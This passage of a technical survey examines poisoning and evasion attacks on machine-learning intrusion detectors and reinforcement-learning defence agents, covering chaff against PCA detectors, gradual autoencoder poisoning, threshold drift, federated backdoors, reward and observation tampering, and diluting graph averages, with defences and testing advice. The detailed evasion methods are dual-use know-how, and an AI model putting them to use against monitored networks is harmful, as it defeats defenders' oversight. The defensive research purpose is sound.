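Some detectors use a learned model of how traffic varies as their baseline, instead of an average. In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) poisoned one such detector, designed for internet backbones. It uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few directions in which traffic across all links varies most. It treats variation in those directions as normal and raises an alert when there is too much variation outside them. An attacker who plans to flood a victim along a certain route can first send extra traffic, called chaff, along that route during the training week. The detector then learns to treat large swings on that route as normal.

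The experiments used 2004 traffic from Abilene, a US research network with 144 routes between its nodes. Before poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of simulated floods. One attacker could see only the traffic on the link where the chaff entered, and added chaff when that link was already busy. By increasing average traffic on the affected links by 10%, this attacker raised the miss rate to 28%. An attacker who could see the whole network, including its future traffic, raised it to 38%.

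Gradual poisoning also works. In another test, the attacker increased the traffic slightly each week, and the detector retrained weekly on whatever it had not flagged. Growth of 5% a week raised the FNR to 50% in three weeks, and growth of 15% raised it above 70%. The detector's filter rejected only about 5% of the chaff on the slower schedules. On the fastest schedule, it rejected more at first but dropped to a similar level after about a month.

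These weekly results come from simulated traffic, because the real Abilene traffic changed so much that the PCA detector did not work consistently from one week to the next. Rubinstein and colleagues reason that steady traffic is easier for the detector, so a failure there is strong evidence against it. Their reasoning is fair for the detector, but changing traffic also makes the attack harder, because a new pattern of use can undo the effect of three weeks of chaff.

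The defence, also called ANTIDOTE, replaces the statistics that outliers can distort. For example, the five leftover values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 have a mean of 22 and a standard deviation of about 44, both almost entirely due to the last value. Their median is 3, and their median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance from the median, is 1. ANTIDOTE looks for the directions with the largest MAD instead of the largest variance, and sets its alert threshold from the median and MAD of the leftover values.

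Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, reports that replacing PCA with ANTIDOTE roughly halves the attacker's success for any given amount of chaff, while the two detectors perform about equally well on clean data. This result may overstate ANTIDOTE's robustness, because the experiment included no chaff optimised against the MAD. The attack with full knowledge of the network was designed against PCA, so it was the most effective attack on PCA and the least effective on ANTIDOTE. A tester should optimise chaff against the MAD before relying on the figure.

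### Teaching an autoencoder to accept one attack

A cut-off on false alarms won't stop an attacker who avoids causing them. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) describes such an attack on an autoencoder that monitors the sensors of a water-treatment plant and is retrained only on data that raised no alert. The attacker controls one sensor and wants to report a false water level later, so that a tank overflows or runs dry. Each poisoning sample is a series of slightly false readings that must pass the current detector, and the retrained detector must still accept normal data. If normal data starts to raise alerts, the attacker mixes in clean samples until the alerts stop.

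The simpler of the two methods moves the false readings in steps from normal towards the planned attack, taking a smaller step whenever the last one would have raised an alert. The table shows how many samples it needed for three attacks from SWaT, a dataset from a scaled-down water treatment plant. The sequence length is the number of consecutive readings that the autoencoder rebuilds together. The last column uses a stricter alert threshold, 0.1 instead of 0.2.

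| Sequence length | Level falsely set very high | Level falsely set very low | Level falsely lowered bit by bit (strict threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | Failed |
| 20 | 6 | 35 | Failed |
| 30 | 15 | 32 | Failed |

Longer sequences help because each false reading has to fit in with more of its neighbours. They lowered the detector's average F1 score on all attacks in the dataset only slightly, from 0.846 to between 0.824 and 0.831. Lowering the threshold also helped. At 0.2, the gradual attack in the last column needed only one or two samples at every sequence length. Kravchik and colleagues found that the threshold could go down to 0.05 without false alarms on this dataset, so the 0.2 setting made the attack easier without reducing false alarms.

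They also ran two autoencoders side by side, one on short sequences and one on long ones, and raised an alert if either detected an anomaly. On artificial signals, the attacker needed 8 samples to poison the short-sequence autoencoder, 5 to poison the long-sequence one and 62 to poison both together. The result is promising for such a simple change, but it comes from a single test with the simpler attack.

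The attacker in these experiments knew the model and the retraining schedule, and each step of the calculation took roughly 30 to 80 seconds. Nobody tried the attack on a running plant. Earlier the same year, *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) had reached the opposite conclusion, finding that an autoencoder retrained during use resisted poisoning for all ten relevant attacks in SWaT.

The two results show how much the outcome of a poisoning test depends on the attacker's method. In Kravchik and colleagues' study, the gradient method failed at every sequence length for one attack, which reported a low level in a tank, but the simple step-by-step method succeeded with 11 to 39 samples. If they had used only the gradient method, they would have recorded the detector as robust. A failed poisoning test is therefore weak evidence of robustness until at least one quite different method has also failed.

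### Thresholds that follow recent scores

A threshold set from last week's scores is easy to corrupt, even if the model never changes. Suppose the threshold is set 20% above the highest score that raised no alert. An attacker can then raise the threshold by almost 20% a week by sending one flow each week that scores just under it. After ten weeks the threshold is about six times as high. These flows can be harmless, so an analyst who inspects them will find nothing wrong.

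A percentile rule avoids this but can lower the threshold too far. Suppose the accounting firm sets its threshold, each time it refits, at the 99th percentile of scores from the flows that raised no alert. The first threshold flags 1% of benign traffic. The second is fitted only to the remaining 99%, so it excludes the top 1% of those too and flags about 2% of new benign traffic. By the tenth threshold the detector flags 9.6%, even with no attacker. The administrator will probably respond by raising the threshold by hand, perhaps too far.

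The firm could avoid the problem by setting the threshold on a fixed collection of checked benign flows. If the threshold has to follow recent traffic, the median and MAD are harder to move than the maximum or the standard deviation, but an attacker can still shift them. For example, if 10% of the week's scores come from an attacker and are all high, the median rises to about the 56th percentile of the benign scores.

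When several organisations share a model, one of them can corrupt the alert threshold for all. F-Secure's *Poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* considers a detector that scores how common it is for one program to start another, with low scores for unusual starts. A malicious participant reports many rare but harmless program starts that are unrelated to the planned attack. These add so many low scores that the thresholds for every category of anomaly fall, and the planned attack is no longer rare enough to trigger an alert. Checking the records for the program starts used in the attack would not reveal the poisoning, because the attacker never altered them.

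### Learning from its own labels

A detector that retrains on its own labels can reinforce its mistakes. Suppose the training data contains 100 flows of a certain kind, 45 of them malicious. A classifier gives such a flow a 45% probability of being malicious and, because this is below 50%, labels it benign. If the attacker then sends 100 more such flows, they all enter the training data as benign, and the share labelled malicious falls to 45 out of 200, or 22.5%. Similar flows that used to score just above 50% may now score below it, so the attacker can send those next.

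An autoencoder trained on "everything without an alert" has the same problem, even though it uses no explicit labels. Kravchik and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Madani and Vlajic in which the attacker gradually added existing malicious samples to an autoencoder's training data as if they were normal. The detector's own labels can also give a reinforcement-learning agent false rewards.

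The obvious remedy is to get labels from outside the loop by having analysts label a random sample of accepted flows. The sample has to come from accepted flows because analysts already look at the alerts. If 1% of accepted flows are malicious, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one malicious flow. This works well against mislabelled attacks but badly against chaff, which is ordinary traffic that an analyst would correctly label as harmless.

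### When a score becomes another model's input

Many detectors pass their anomaly scores on to a second model, so a corrupted score can affect more than the flow or process it belongs to. *Attack Effect Model based Malicious Behavior Detection* (Wang, Bu and colleagues, 2025) describes one example, FEAD, which analyses a provenance graph, a record of which processes, files and network connections acted on one another on a computer. Malicious activity tends to form clusters in such a graph, so FEAD gives more weight to vertices that look anomalous and to their neighbours. Using these clusters improved its F1 score by 9.52%.

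In a simplified example, the second model gives each vertex the average of its own score and its neighbour's score, and raises an alert above 0.5. A malicious process scores 0.9, and the file it wrote scores 0.3. Both end up at 0.6, so the detector also catches the file, whose own score was too low to raise an alert. If poisoning lowers the process's score to 0.2, both end up at 0.25 and the detector misses both. A falsely high score on a shared server could also make every program that uses it look malicious.

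Wang and colleagues assume that the system starts in a benign state and that attackers have not altered the logs. These assumptions are common in this line of research, but they exclude an intruder who is already present when the detector learns its baseline. A buyer therefore cannot use the reported F1 score to judge how the detector would perform in that case.

Refitting the first model can cause errors in the second even without an attack. If the second model learned from scores between 0 and 1, and the refitted first model produces scores between 0 and 0.2, the second model will treat even the highest scores as low. The same problem applies to Kitsune, whose final autoencoder takes the errors of several smaller ones as input. Testers should therefore save the scores from a poisoned run, feed them to the unpoisoned second model, and measure the final FNR. They should also compare the distribution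 of scores before and after every refit, and retrain both models together if it has changed.

### Backdoors in jointly trained detectors

In federated learning, several organisations train one model without sharing their traffic. Each organisation, called a client, trains on its own data and sends the resulting model changes to a server, which combines them, typically by averaging. No one else can inspect a client's flows, so a malicious client can poison its training data in private.

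Merzouk tested backdoors in an intrusion detector of this kind. Each trigger, the pattern that sets off a backdoor, was a chosen value in one or more features. One trigger was CON, a value of the connection-state feature. The experiments measured the attack's success and the model's accuracy while varying which feature carried the trigger, how many features it used, and how many clients were malicious, with up to 200 malicious clients in groups of 10 to 500. Merzouk found that each setting could determine whether the backdoor worked, provided the attacker adjusted it carefully. Testing one trigger with one number of malicious clients therefore gives little evidence about other triggers and numbers.

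Accuracy understates the effect of a backdoor even more than it understates the effect of evasion. If 38% of the test flows are malicious and one in 200 of those carries the trigger, a perfect backdoor would lower accuracy by at most 0.19 percentage points.

A better test puts possible triggers on malicious flows that the model normally detects and measures the FNR for each trigger. This is feasible when triggers are simple. The binary columns of NSL-KDD allow 84 single-column triggers and at most 3,486 pairs, but about 95,000 combinations of three columns. For features such as the protocol, the tester should replace the old category with the new one. The tester should also run the same test on a clean model, because some values really do make a flow more likely to be benign.

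The server can also combine the clients' changes by taking their median instead of their average. If five clients send changes of 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 5.0 to one weight, the average is about 1.08 but the median is 0.11. F-Secure also discusses detecting poisoned client models and discarding them before merging. Both approaches can penalise an honest client whose traffic is unusual, such as the only factory in a group of offices. They also work less well against a backdoor whose changes are no larger than those from other clients.

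### Checking and undoing a refit

No single defence covers all of these attacks, so it makes sense to match each one to the kind of poisoning it can stop.

| Poisoning | Defence | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| One extreme flow stretches a scaling range | Frozen or percentile ranges | Many moderately large flows, if the range follows percentiles |
| One machine drags the average | A record of each training row's origin, with a cap per machine | Several compromised machines, or forged addresses |
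| Chaff makes large swings look normal | Median and MAD in place of mean and variance | Chaff designed against the median and MAD |
| False readings teach the model one attack | Known attacks, scored after every refit | An attack unlike any in the collection |
| The detector labels attacks as benign | Human labels for a random sample of accepted flows | Harmless-looking chaff |
| A client plants a backdoor | Screening of client models and a search for triggers | Triggers that combine many features |

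A record of where each training row came from, known as data provenance, is useful after an attack as well as before it. If the firm discovers that a laptop was compromised in March, it can remove that laptop's flows from then on and retrain. Without the record, it would have to discard everyone's data for the period or keep the poisoned rows.

A stricter version of the held-out check screens new data before it enters training. The defender trains one model with a batch of new data and one without it, and rejects the batch if it makes the results worse. Nelson used a defence of this type, called Reject On Negative Impact, for a spam filter. An attacker who controlled 101 messages in a training set of about 10,000 could make the filter block so much legitimate mail that it became unusable. Damage this concentrated is easy to measure, but each batch in a slow poisoning attack may do so little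 harm by itself that it passes the check.

*A Behaviour-Informed Approach to Mitigate Poisoning Attacks for Machine Learning* (Paracha, 2026) presents SecureLearn, a defence for classifiers in general. Neural networks trained with it kept a recall of at least 97% against all the poisoning attacks tested, but recall fell as low as 57% for a simpler type of model trained on images of handwritten digits. These results are only indirect evidence for an anomaly detector that refits every week on its own traffic, because SecureLearn protects general classifiers.

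To detect slow poisoning, the defender should compare each new version with a fixed old one that somebody has checked, not just with the previous refit. Traffic that grows by 5% a week never exceeds a 10% limit on weekly changes, but after eight weeks it has grown by 48%. Legitimate changes in the business will also set off some alarms.

Keeping old versions of the model makes it possible to undo an attack, but the firm has to keep them for longer than the slowest attack it wants to survive. If an attacker has been stretching a scaling range for six months, four weekly copies will all contain the stretched range. Restoring the model is also not enough if the poisoned flows are still in the stored data, because the next refit will learn from them again. If a rise in false alarms triggers the restore automatically, as in Kloft and Laskov's scheme, an attacker can cause false alarms on purpose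 to keep the detector on an old baseline. An automatic restore should therefore also alert the administrator, who can decide when updates may start again.

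## Testing agents that learn from alerts and rewards

The accounting firm's autoencoder learns from the firm's traffic once a week, but a reinforcement-learning agent that keeps learning may update after every few decisions. Its rewards, observations and stored experience are all training data. If the detector misses a compromised host, a response agent that relies on the detector's alerts makes a bad decision and also learns from an incorrect observation of the host's state.

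Some agents use prioritised replay, which trains more often on stored experiences that the network predicts badly. This helps an attacker who tampers with rewards, because a false reward can produce a large error. If the agent expects a reward of 1 and the attacker changes the recorded reward to −1, the error is 2. An agent that samples in proportion to the error then trains on this record 20 times as often as on one with an error of 0.1.

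### What flipped rewards do

Suppose an attacker flips the sign of each reward with probability p, whatever the state or action. A reward of r then has the expected value

(1 − p) · r + p · (−r) = (1 − 2p) · r

and the gap between the expected rewards of any two actions shrinks by the same factor, 1 − 2p. For an obvious attack, an RL detector earns +1 for the right label and −1 for the wrong one, a gap of 2. Flipping 5% of rewards reduces the gap to 1.8, and flipping 30% reduces it to 0.8. The better action stays ahead until p reaches one half. The same holds for a response agent, because a Q-value is a sum of discounted rewards. All true Q-values shrink by the same factor, and the best policy remains the best.

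Randomly flipping rewards slows learning because the agent needs more of them to distinguish the average reward for the right label from noise. For example, getting that average two standard errors above zero takes about 21 rewards when the flip probability p is 30% and nearly 400 when it is 45%.

Targeted flips are far more dangerous than random ones. Suppose slow uploads of stolen files make up 2% of an RL detector's experience, and the attacker flips all the rewards on those flows and only those. For these flows p is 1, so the gap of 2 becomes −2 and the detector learns to label them benign. Flipping just over half of these rewards, or slightly more than 1% of all rewards, would be enough in the long run. If the attacker instead flipped 2% of all rewards at random, every gap would shrink by 4% and no decision would change.

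As with a backdoor, overall accuracy barely shows the damage. If the detector used to catch all the slow uploads, its false-negative rate (FNR) on them rises from 0 to 100%, but its accuracy falls by only two percentage points. Its overall FNR rises by about five points if 38% of all flows are malicious. A tester therefore needs to measure the FNR separately for each type of attack, and should aim flips at the types that would hurt the company most.

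This calculation assumes that the network distinguishes slow uploads from all other traffic. If they look almost the same as another attack that receives correct rewards, the network will give both similar Q-values. The correct rewards may then limit the damage to the Q-values for slow uploads, or the damage may spread to the other attack and become easier to notice.

### Two false readings per step

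Han, Rubinstein and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking*, poisoned the training of agents that respond to intrusions. In a software-defined network, a central program controls the switches, so an agent can isolate a machine by sending that program a command. Their emulated network had 32 nodes and 48 links. The intruder started with control of three nodes and spread from node to node towards a critical server.

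At each step the agent saw 80 bits, one for each node (compromised or not) and one for each link (on or off). It could isolate and patch a node, reconnect a node, move the server, or do nothing. The team trained one agent with A3C and one with double DQN (DDQN), a variant of DQN that reduces overestimation of Q-values. Without poisoning, both agents saved the server. The DDQN agent kept 21 nodes uncompromised and connected to the server, and the A3C agent kept 20.

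The team flipped rewards in at most 5% of the DDQN agent's experiences. In each batch, the attack picked rewards whose reversal would increase the network's training error. This delayed training, sometimes considerably, but the agent still learned the best actions. The result resembles that of random flips. The attack did not try to reverse one particular decision, so the experiment does not show that an agent would withstand flips aimed at, say, the isolation of one server.

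False observations did much more harm. The attacker changed two bits of the next state, so that one healthy node looked compromised and one compromised node looked healthy. It chose the two nodes whose false readings made the agent's preferred action look worst. The average number of preserved nodes fell from 21 to 3.3 for DDQN and from 20 to 4.9 for A3C.

The reward attack altered 5% of experiences, while the observation attack could alter every one, though only 2 of the 80 bits each time. The results therefore don't show that observations are more vulnerable than rewards. A fair comparison would require tampering with the same share of experiences. However, the team found that false readings still worked when the attacker could add them only in the first three steps of each training episode.

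The unrestricted attack also needs influence over readings from many nodes. Even when limited to two candidate nodes for each kind of error, the attack cut the number of nodes the agents preserved by more than half. This limited version is closer to what an intruder could do by hiding on one host and staging a false alarm about another. Choosing the false readings with a substitute agent worked almost as well as using the target agent itself.

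As a countermeasure, the team raised positive rewards by 5%, capped at 1, whenever the agent had chosen its action deliberately rather than at random. The DDQN agent became much less vulnerable to the restricted attack. But the bonus reinforces the agent's current preferences, so it helps only if those are roughly right when the poisoning starts. The team called the results preliminary, and a year later it reported that the method did not work well on a larger network.

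### An attacker who sees part of the network

The larger network in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (Han, Hubczenko and colleagues, 2019) had 100 nodes and 172 links. The attacker could see 34 nodes in one set-up and 51 in the other. Without poisoning, the best policy preserved 92 nodes in the first set-up and 82 in the second.

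The attacker trained a substitute DDQN agent on the visible part of the network and used it to choose which nodes to misreport to the real agent, from a short list of up to eight healthy nodes and two compromised ones. In the strongest attack, the attacker saw 51 nodes and falsified the readings of up to two healthy and two compromised nodes per step. This changed at most four of the 272 bits in each state, or about 1.5%, and the attacker took the critical server in almost every run.

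Ordinary detector errors were much less harmful. The detection rate had no obvious effect on the final results as long as it was at least 75%, so the agent could cope with a detector that missed a quarter of compromises at random. It could not cope with a few misses and false alarms chosen to mislead it, and a test that adds random noise to the alerts would not reveal this weakness.

The number of poisoned steps also mattered. With six healthy nodes on the list, one error of each kind per step did more harm than two of each, probably because the attacker could then poison more steps. Testers should report both the share of experiences they changed and the number of changes in each one.

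The team's new countermeasure, inversion, tries to undo the false readings. For each experience, the defender searches all the nodes for the changes that would most increase the Q-value of the agent's preferred action or, for A3C, the action's probability. The agent then trains on the corrected state. With inversion, the intruder took the critical server in less than 30% of runs on average, down from almost 100%. The true number of errors of each kind was two, but inversion also worked when the defender assumed one or three. When there was no attack, agents using inversion still learned the best actions in most cases.

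Inversion slows training considerably because it checks all 100 nodes for every experience. It can also support the wrong action. The defender does not know which action the agent would have preferred in the true state, so the algorithm uses the action the agent prefers in the tampered state, and the false readings may already have changed that preference. The attacker in these experiments did not know about the defence. An attacker who did could look for readings that still mislead the agent after the correction, and a tester should try this before relying on the 30% figure.

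### Poisoning the decision when to act

Some response agents have the simpler task of choosing when to intervene, which is called an optimal-stopping problem. Intervening too early interrupts legitimate work, while waiting too long gives the intruder more time.

Poisoned rewards can delay an agent's intervention. Suppose the agent gains 10 points for stopping a real intrusion and loses 10 for a false alarm. If we ignore the value of waiting for more evidence, it should act once it estimates that an intrusion is more likely than not. If an attacker makes the penalty for a false alarm appear to be 90 points, the agent waits until the probability reaches 90%. If each new alert doubles the odds of an intrusion, the agent needs four more alerts after passing the original 50% threshold before it acts.

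*Investigation of Poisoning Effects and Defensive Measures on Reinforcement Learning-based Intrusion Response* (2025), an engineering report from the Algerian computing school ESTIN, studies how poisoning a reinforcement-learning response agent affects its performance and the length of intrusions in the CSLE simulation framework. Intrusion length is a good measure because a delayed response can allow serious harm even if the agent eventually stops every intruder. The proposed defence is a second agent, the MetaAgent, which adjusts the rewards during training. The report is student work, and limited computing power kept its experiments small, so it is more useful as a model for a test than as evidence that the defence works. Anyone repeating the test should also try to poison the MetaAgent, since it learns from the same environment.

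### The smallest change that installs a policy

A more capable attacker would choose a target policy and look for the cheapest set of false rewards that makes an agent adopt it. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, write this as an optimisation problem. If R is the list of true rewards and R̂ the poisoned one, the attacker chooses R̂ to

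minimise ‖R̂ − R‖ subject to score(target) ≥ score(π) + κ for every other policy π

where each policy is a fixed choice of action for every state. The score is the policy's discounted total reward under R̂, multiplied by 1 − γ, and κ is the margin by which the attacker wants the target policy to win.

For example, an agent may repeatedly have to choose between isolating an infected laptop, which earns a true reward of 1.0, and waiting, which earns 0.4. To make waiting appear better by 0.1, an attacker has to shift the difference between the two rewards by 0.7. The smallest change splits this shift evenly, lowering the reward for isolating to 0.65 and raising the reward for waiting to 0.75, so an agent that trusts these rewards will always wait.

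The defence exploits the attacker's thrift. The cheapest attack stops as soon as it reaches the margin, so an agent that knows κ = 0.1 has reason to be suspicious when waiting beats isolating by exactly 0.1. The true rewards could be 0.65 + α for isolating and 0.75 − α for waiting, where α is any number from zero upwards. If the agent isolates the laptop with probability x, its true score is

0.65x + 0.75(1 − x) + α(2x − 1)

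When x is below ½, a large enough α makes this score arbitrarily low. When x is at least ½, the worst case is α = 0, and choosing x = ½ gives the highest guaranteed score, 0.70. With the actual rewards of 1.0 and 0.4, the agent also earns 0.70, compared with 0.4 if it had optimized for the poisoned rewards.

In general, Banihashem and colleagues prove that the defended policy's true score is at least as high as its score under the poisoned rewards. The agent can calculate the latter, which gives it a lower bound on its true score. The defended policy is guaranteed to beat the attacker's only under a further condition, and if actions also have little effect on which states come next, the defence can remove about half of the loss, as in the example. Without the further condition, some true rewards would make the defended policy worse than the attacker's by an arbitrarily large amount. Isolating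 a host has a large effect on what happens next, so the case where actions have little effect fits an RL detector better than a response agent.

The guarantee also depends on strong assumptions. The agent must know how its actions change the state, the number of states must be finite, and every state must be reachable under every policy. The most important assumption is that the attacker makes the smallest change that achieves its goal. In practice the agent would not know κ, so it has to assume an upper limit for it.

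Suppose the agent assumes that the attacker's margin, κ, is at most 0.2. An attacker who picks a margin of 0.25 has to shift the difference by 0.85 instead of 0.7. This 21% larger shift makes the defence useless, because the agent then accepts the poisoned rewards as true. A high limit on κ can make the agent distrust genuine rewards. If nobody has tampered with the rewards and waiting really is better by 0.1, the agent still isolates the laptop half the time and earns 0.70 instead of 0.75.

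The experiments used three small artificial environments. In the simplest, with four states, the best policy had a true score of 0.34, the attacker's policy −0.42 and the defended policy 0.03. (The paper labels −0.42 as the poisoned score but apparently swaps two numbers, since otherwise the defence would have made things worse.) Random noise added after the attack weakened the defence by hiding the exact margins that reveal the attack. This is a serious problem for an agent on a live network, which must estimate rewards from noisy experience.

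### When a cheap attack is impossible

An attacker can also falsify rewards one by one while the agent learns. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) examines when such an attack can succeed with a total amount of tampering that grows more slowly than the number of training episodes.

To keep tampering to a minimum, an attacker has to leave the reward for the target action alone and make the alternatives look worse, because the agent will eventually take the target action almost every time. As the agent stops trying the alternatives, the amount of tampering per episode falls towards zero.

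An attacker may be unable to change the reward for one action without changing the reward for another if the actions share features. Suppose the reward is a single feature multiplied by a weight of 0.8, and the feature is 0.5 for waiting and 1.0 for isolating. The reward is then 0.4 for waiting and 0.8 for isolating. An attacker who must keep the reward for waiting at 0.4 can't change the weight, so the reward for isolating can't change either. If isolating had a second feature of its own, the attacker could lower that feature's weight to reduce the reward for isolating without changing the reward for waiting.

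Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues turn this into an exact test for environments in which rewards and state changes are linear in known features. The test calculates the largest margin the target policy can gain while its own rewards stay unchanged. An attacker can succeed with little tampering if and only if this margin is above zero. For deep reinforcement learning, the team first learns a linear approximation of the environment. The proof then applies to the approximation and might not hold for the original environment, so a negative result suggests, but does not prove, that a real response agent is safe from such attacks.

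According to the theory, a successful attacker changes fewer and fewer rewards as training goes on, so recent rewards may show no sign of tampering. A company should therefore keep its early training records and check a sample of the rewards in them against what happened on the network.

If an agent trains only on stored data, the defender can try to prove how much poisoning it tolerates. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates two kinds of guarantee: that the agent's action in a given state stays the same, and that its expected total reward stays above a certain level. It treats tampering during data collection separately from later changes to individual records. Freezing the network's weights does not always remove the risk, because some agents adapt to recent rewards without changing their weights. *Robust In-Context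 Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) considers an attacker who corrupts a fraction of those rewards while the agent is in use.

### An opponent that leaves the data alone

An attacker can also defeat a response agent by behaving in ways the agent did not encounter in training. Researchers have mostly tested such agents against scripted opponents that never change their tactics. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 recurring pitfalls in this field, and *TRIDENT* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) describes the fixed attacker as one of the most common.

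Masukawa and colleagues trained an opponent for each of five defenders. A small language model reads a summary of earlier simulated attacks and proposes a strategy, which another model turns into a program for the simulated attacker. The first model earns reward for progress recorded in the logs, so its strategies improve during training. The defenders stay frozen, and the attacker cannot alter their observations, rewards or stored experience.

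Four of the defenders protect a simulated military network in CAGE Challenge 4, a public benchmark with five cooperating defence agents. The fifth defender works in a simulator called CyberWheel. The table shows each defender's average return, where a return is the sum of rewards over an episode and higher is better for the defender. "Untrained" is the same language model without the practice, and "PPO" is an attacker trained by ordinary reinforcement learning.

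| Defender | Scripted attacker | PPO attacker | Untrained language model | Trident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-based | −202 | −311 | −499 | −2,084 |
| H-MARL, version 3 | −133 | −272 | −598 | −850 |
| H-MARL, version 4 | −941 | −315 | −1,701 | −2,242 |
| MARL | −171 | −262 | −436 | −1,717 |
| PPO defender (CyberWheel) | 4,575 | −66 | 2,108 | 36 |

Over 500 steps, the graph-based defender loses an average of 4.2 points per step against Trident, about ten times the 0.4 it loses against the scripted attacker. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) points out that these losses mainly reflect work that simulated users could not do and services they could not reach, although the defender also loses a point for each attempt to restore a machine. The return of −2,084 against Trident therefore means much more disruption, but it does not show how many machines the attacker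 took or whether it reached the most important ones.

Percentages can mislead here too. Masukawa and colleagues report an average deterioration of 628% across the four CAGE 4 defenders. Version 3 of H-MARL deteriorated by 541% and version 4 by only 138%, but version 4 lost almost twice as many additional points. Its percentage is lower because its starting score was already poor.

The CyberWheel simulator rewards the defender when the attacker falls for a decoy, and Trident learned to give up on suspicious machines after repeated failures. The defender's return would fall even if the attacker only avoided decoys, so the 99% drop does not by itself show that the attacker took over the real servers. The ordinary PPO attacker lowered the return even more than Trident did.

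In CAGE 4, however, the PPO attacker did less damage to version 4 of H-MARL than the scripted attacker did. Trained attackers are not always strong, so a defender may survive a single one only because that attacker is weak.

It is also unclear how much of the damage comes from weaknesses specific to each defender, because a better attacker would do more harm to almost any defender, including a simple set of rules. An untrained attacker that Rice and colleagues wrote by hand lowered a graph-based defender's score from −187 to −1,116. To separate the two effects, a tester could take an attacker trained against one defender and run it against all the others and a rule-based defender. An attacker that does equal damage to all of them is strong in general, whereas one that does well only against the defender it trained against has found a blind spot in that defender.

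### Does practice against varied opponents help?

The obvious remedy is to train the defender against several attackers. Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2024), in *Towards Attacker Type Agnostic Cyber Defense Agents*, tried this in a small simulator with two attackers that also learned. The ransomware attacker's goal was to control at least 80% of the network, and the spy's was to steal data from one valuable machine. Some defenders trained against only one of these attackers, and others trained against either one at random.

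On networks of 50 nodes, the defenders with mixed training did better on average across both attackers. The specialist trained against the spy had the best average score against the spy but did very badly against ransomware. A defender that switches between two sub-policies had the best average across both attackers, 383. But even for the best defender, the average of the middle half of episodes was −326. A victory was worth 5,000 points, so a few wins probably raised the overall average while most episodes ended in defeat.

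*Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (King, Bowman and Huang, 2025) is the source of the graph-based defender that Trident attacked. It also reports related tests in the older CAGE Challenge 2, which has a 13-machine network and two scripted attackers. B-Line is given the fastest route to its target, while Meander explores one part of the network at a time. A defender trained against both did slightly better against Meander than one trained against Meander alone, so training against varied attackers can help even against one the defender has already faced.

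The team then made both attackers slower by having them do nothing on about half of their turns. A contest entry from Cardiff, which had an expert policy for each attacker and chose between them, did up to 1,982% worse against these weaker opponents. It mistook the slow Meander for B-Line and used the wrong expert. One of King's graph-based agents coped well with the same change, and its loss against the slow B-Line fell by half. But success with one kind of change is poor evidence about another, since that agent did almost as badly as choosing actions at random when the team listed the machines in a different order.

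*General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2025) also trained defenders on one of these attackers and tested them on the other. The defender trained on Meander had a return of −15.9 against B-Line, and the one trained on B-Line had a return of −20.8 against Meander, with a spread of 14.5. King's best defenders trained on both attackers scored between about −14 and −17 in episodes of 100 steps. The comparison is rough because the systems differ, but it suggests that switching between these two scripted attackers lowers the return only slightly. The attackers share a simulator and a set of possible actions, so the second one is a mild test.

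None of these experiments trained a new attacker against the finished, frozen defender, which is the test that Trident's targets failed. Masukawa and colleagues leave training defenders against their attacker to future work. This may be hard because a difficult opponent can prevent a defender from learning anything useful, as happened in FARLAND when the thief imitated ordinary users. Starting with weak attackers and gradually adding stronger ones might avoid this problem.

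A fair test would train one defender against a scripted attacker and another against several attackers, for the same number of steps. The tester would then freeze both defenders and train a new attacker against each, with equal effort and several random seeds. If the new attackers do equal damage, the varied training has taught the second defender little beyond how to handle the attackers it trained against.

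## Testing and hardening graph-based detectors

King's response agent represents the network as a graph, as do many detectors. Such a detector judges a flow or a process partly by what surrounds it, which helps it catch attacks whose separate steps look ordinary. A port scan, for example, consists of many small connections, and the detector can recognise it by their spread from one machine. But an attacker can try to evade the detector by changing only what surrounds the malicious activity.

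### From records to a graph

Graph-based network detectors usually represent traffic as a flow graph, in which each node is an endpoint and each edge is a flow with its features. E-GraphSAGE, a supervised detector that several studies attack, treats every combination of IP address and port as a separate node, so one laptop becomes many nodes. Other detectors use a line graph, in which each flow is a node and two flows are neighbours if they share an endpoint.

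On a single computer, the detector builds a provenance graph from the audit log. *GraphFaaS* (Wang, Yegneswaran and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual steps. Processes, files and network connections become nodes, and events such as reading a file become edges. The detector turns text such as command lines and file paths into numbers, which a graph neural network updates. A threshold or a clustering method then picks out the unusual nodes.

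The update works by message passing. In each round, a node collects the representations of its neighbours, combines them, and merges the result with its own. Jiang, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks for Cybersecurity Anomaly Detection*, write this as

h_v(l) = UPDATE( h_v(l − 1), AGGREGATE{ h_u(l − 1) : u is a neighbour of v } )

where h_v(l) is the list of numbers that represents node v after round l. After two rounds, the list also depends on nodes two steps away.

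E-GraphSAGE averages the features of the flows at each endpoint. It classifies a flow by joining the representations of its two endpoints, so the flow's own features reach the classifier only through these averages.

MAGIC, a detector for provenance graphs, is trained by hiding some of the nodes and learning to reconstruct them from the rest of the graph. In use, it compares each node's representation with those of known benign nodes and treats a large distance as an anomaly. Each representation also includes information from the node's neighbours.

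### Hiding in an average

Suppose each flow had a single suspicion score and the detector raised an alert when the average at an endpoint exceeded 0.5. Four suspicious flows that score 0.9 average 0.9 and set off the alert. If the attacker adds twelve ordinary flows that score 0.1, the average becomes

(4 × 0.9 + 12 × 0.1) / 16 = 0.3

and the alert disappears, although the four suspicious flows haven't changed. Five ordinary flows would have been enough, since (3.6 + 0.5) / 9 ≈ 0.46.

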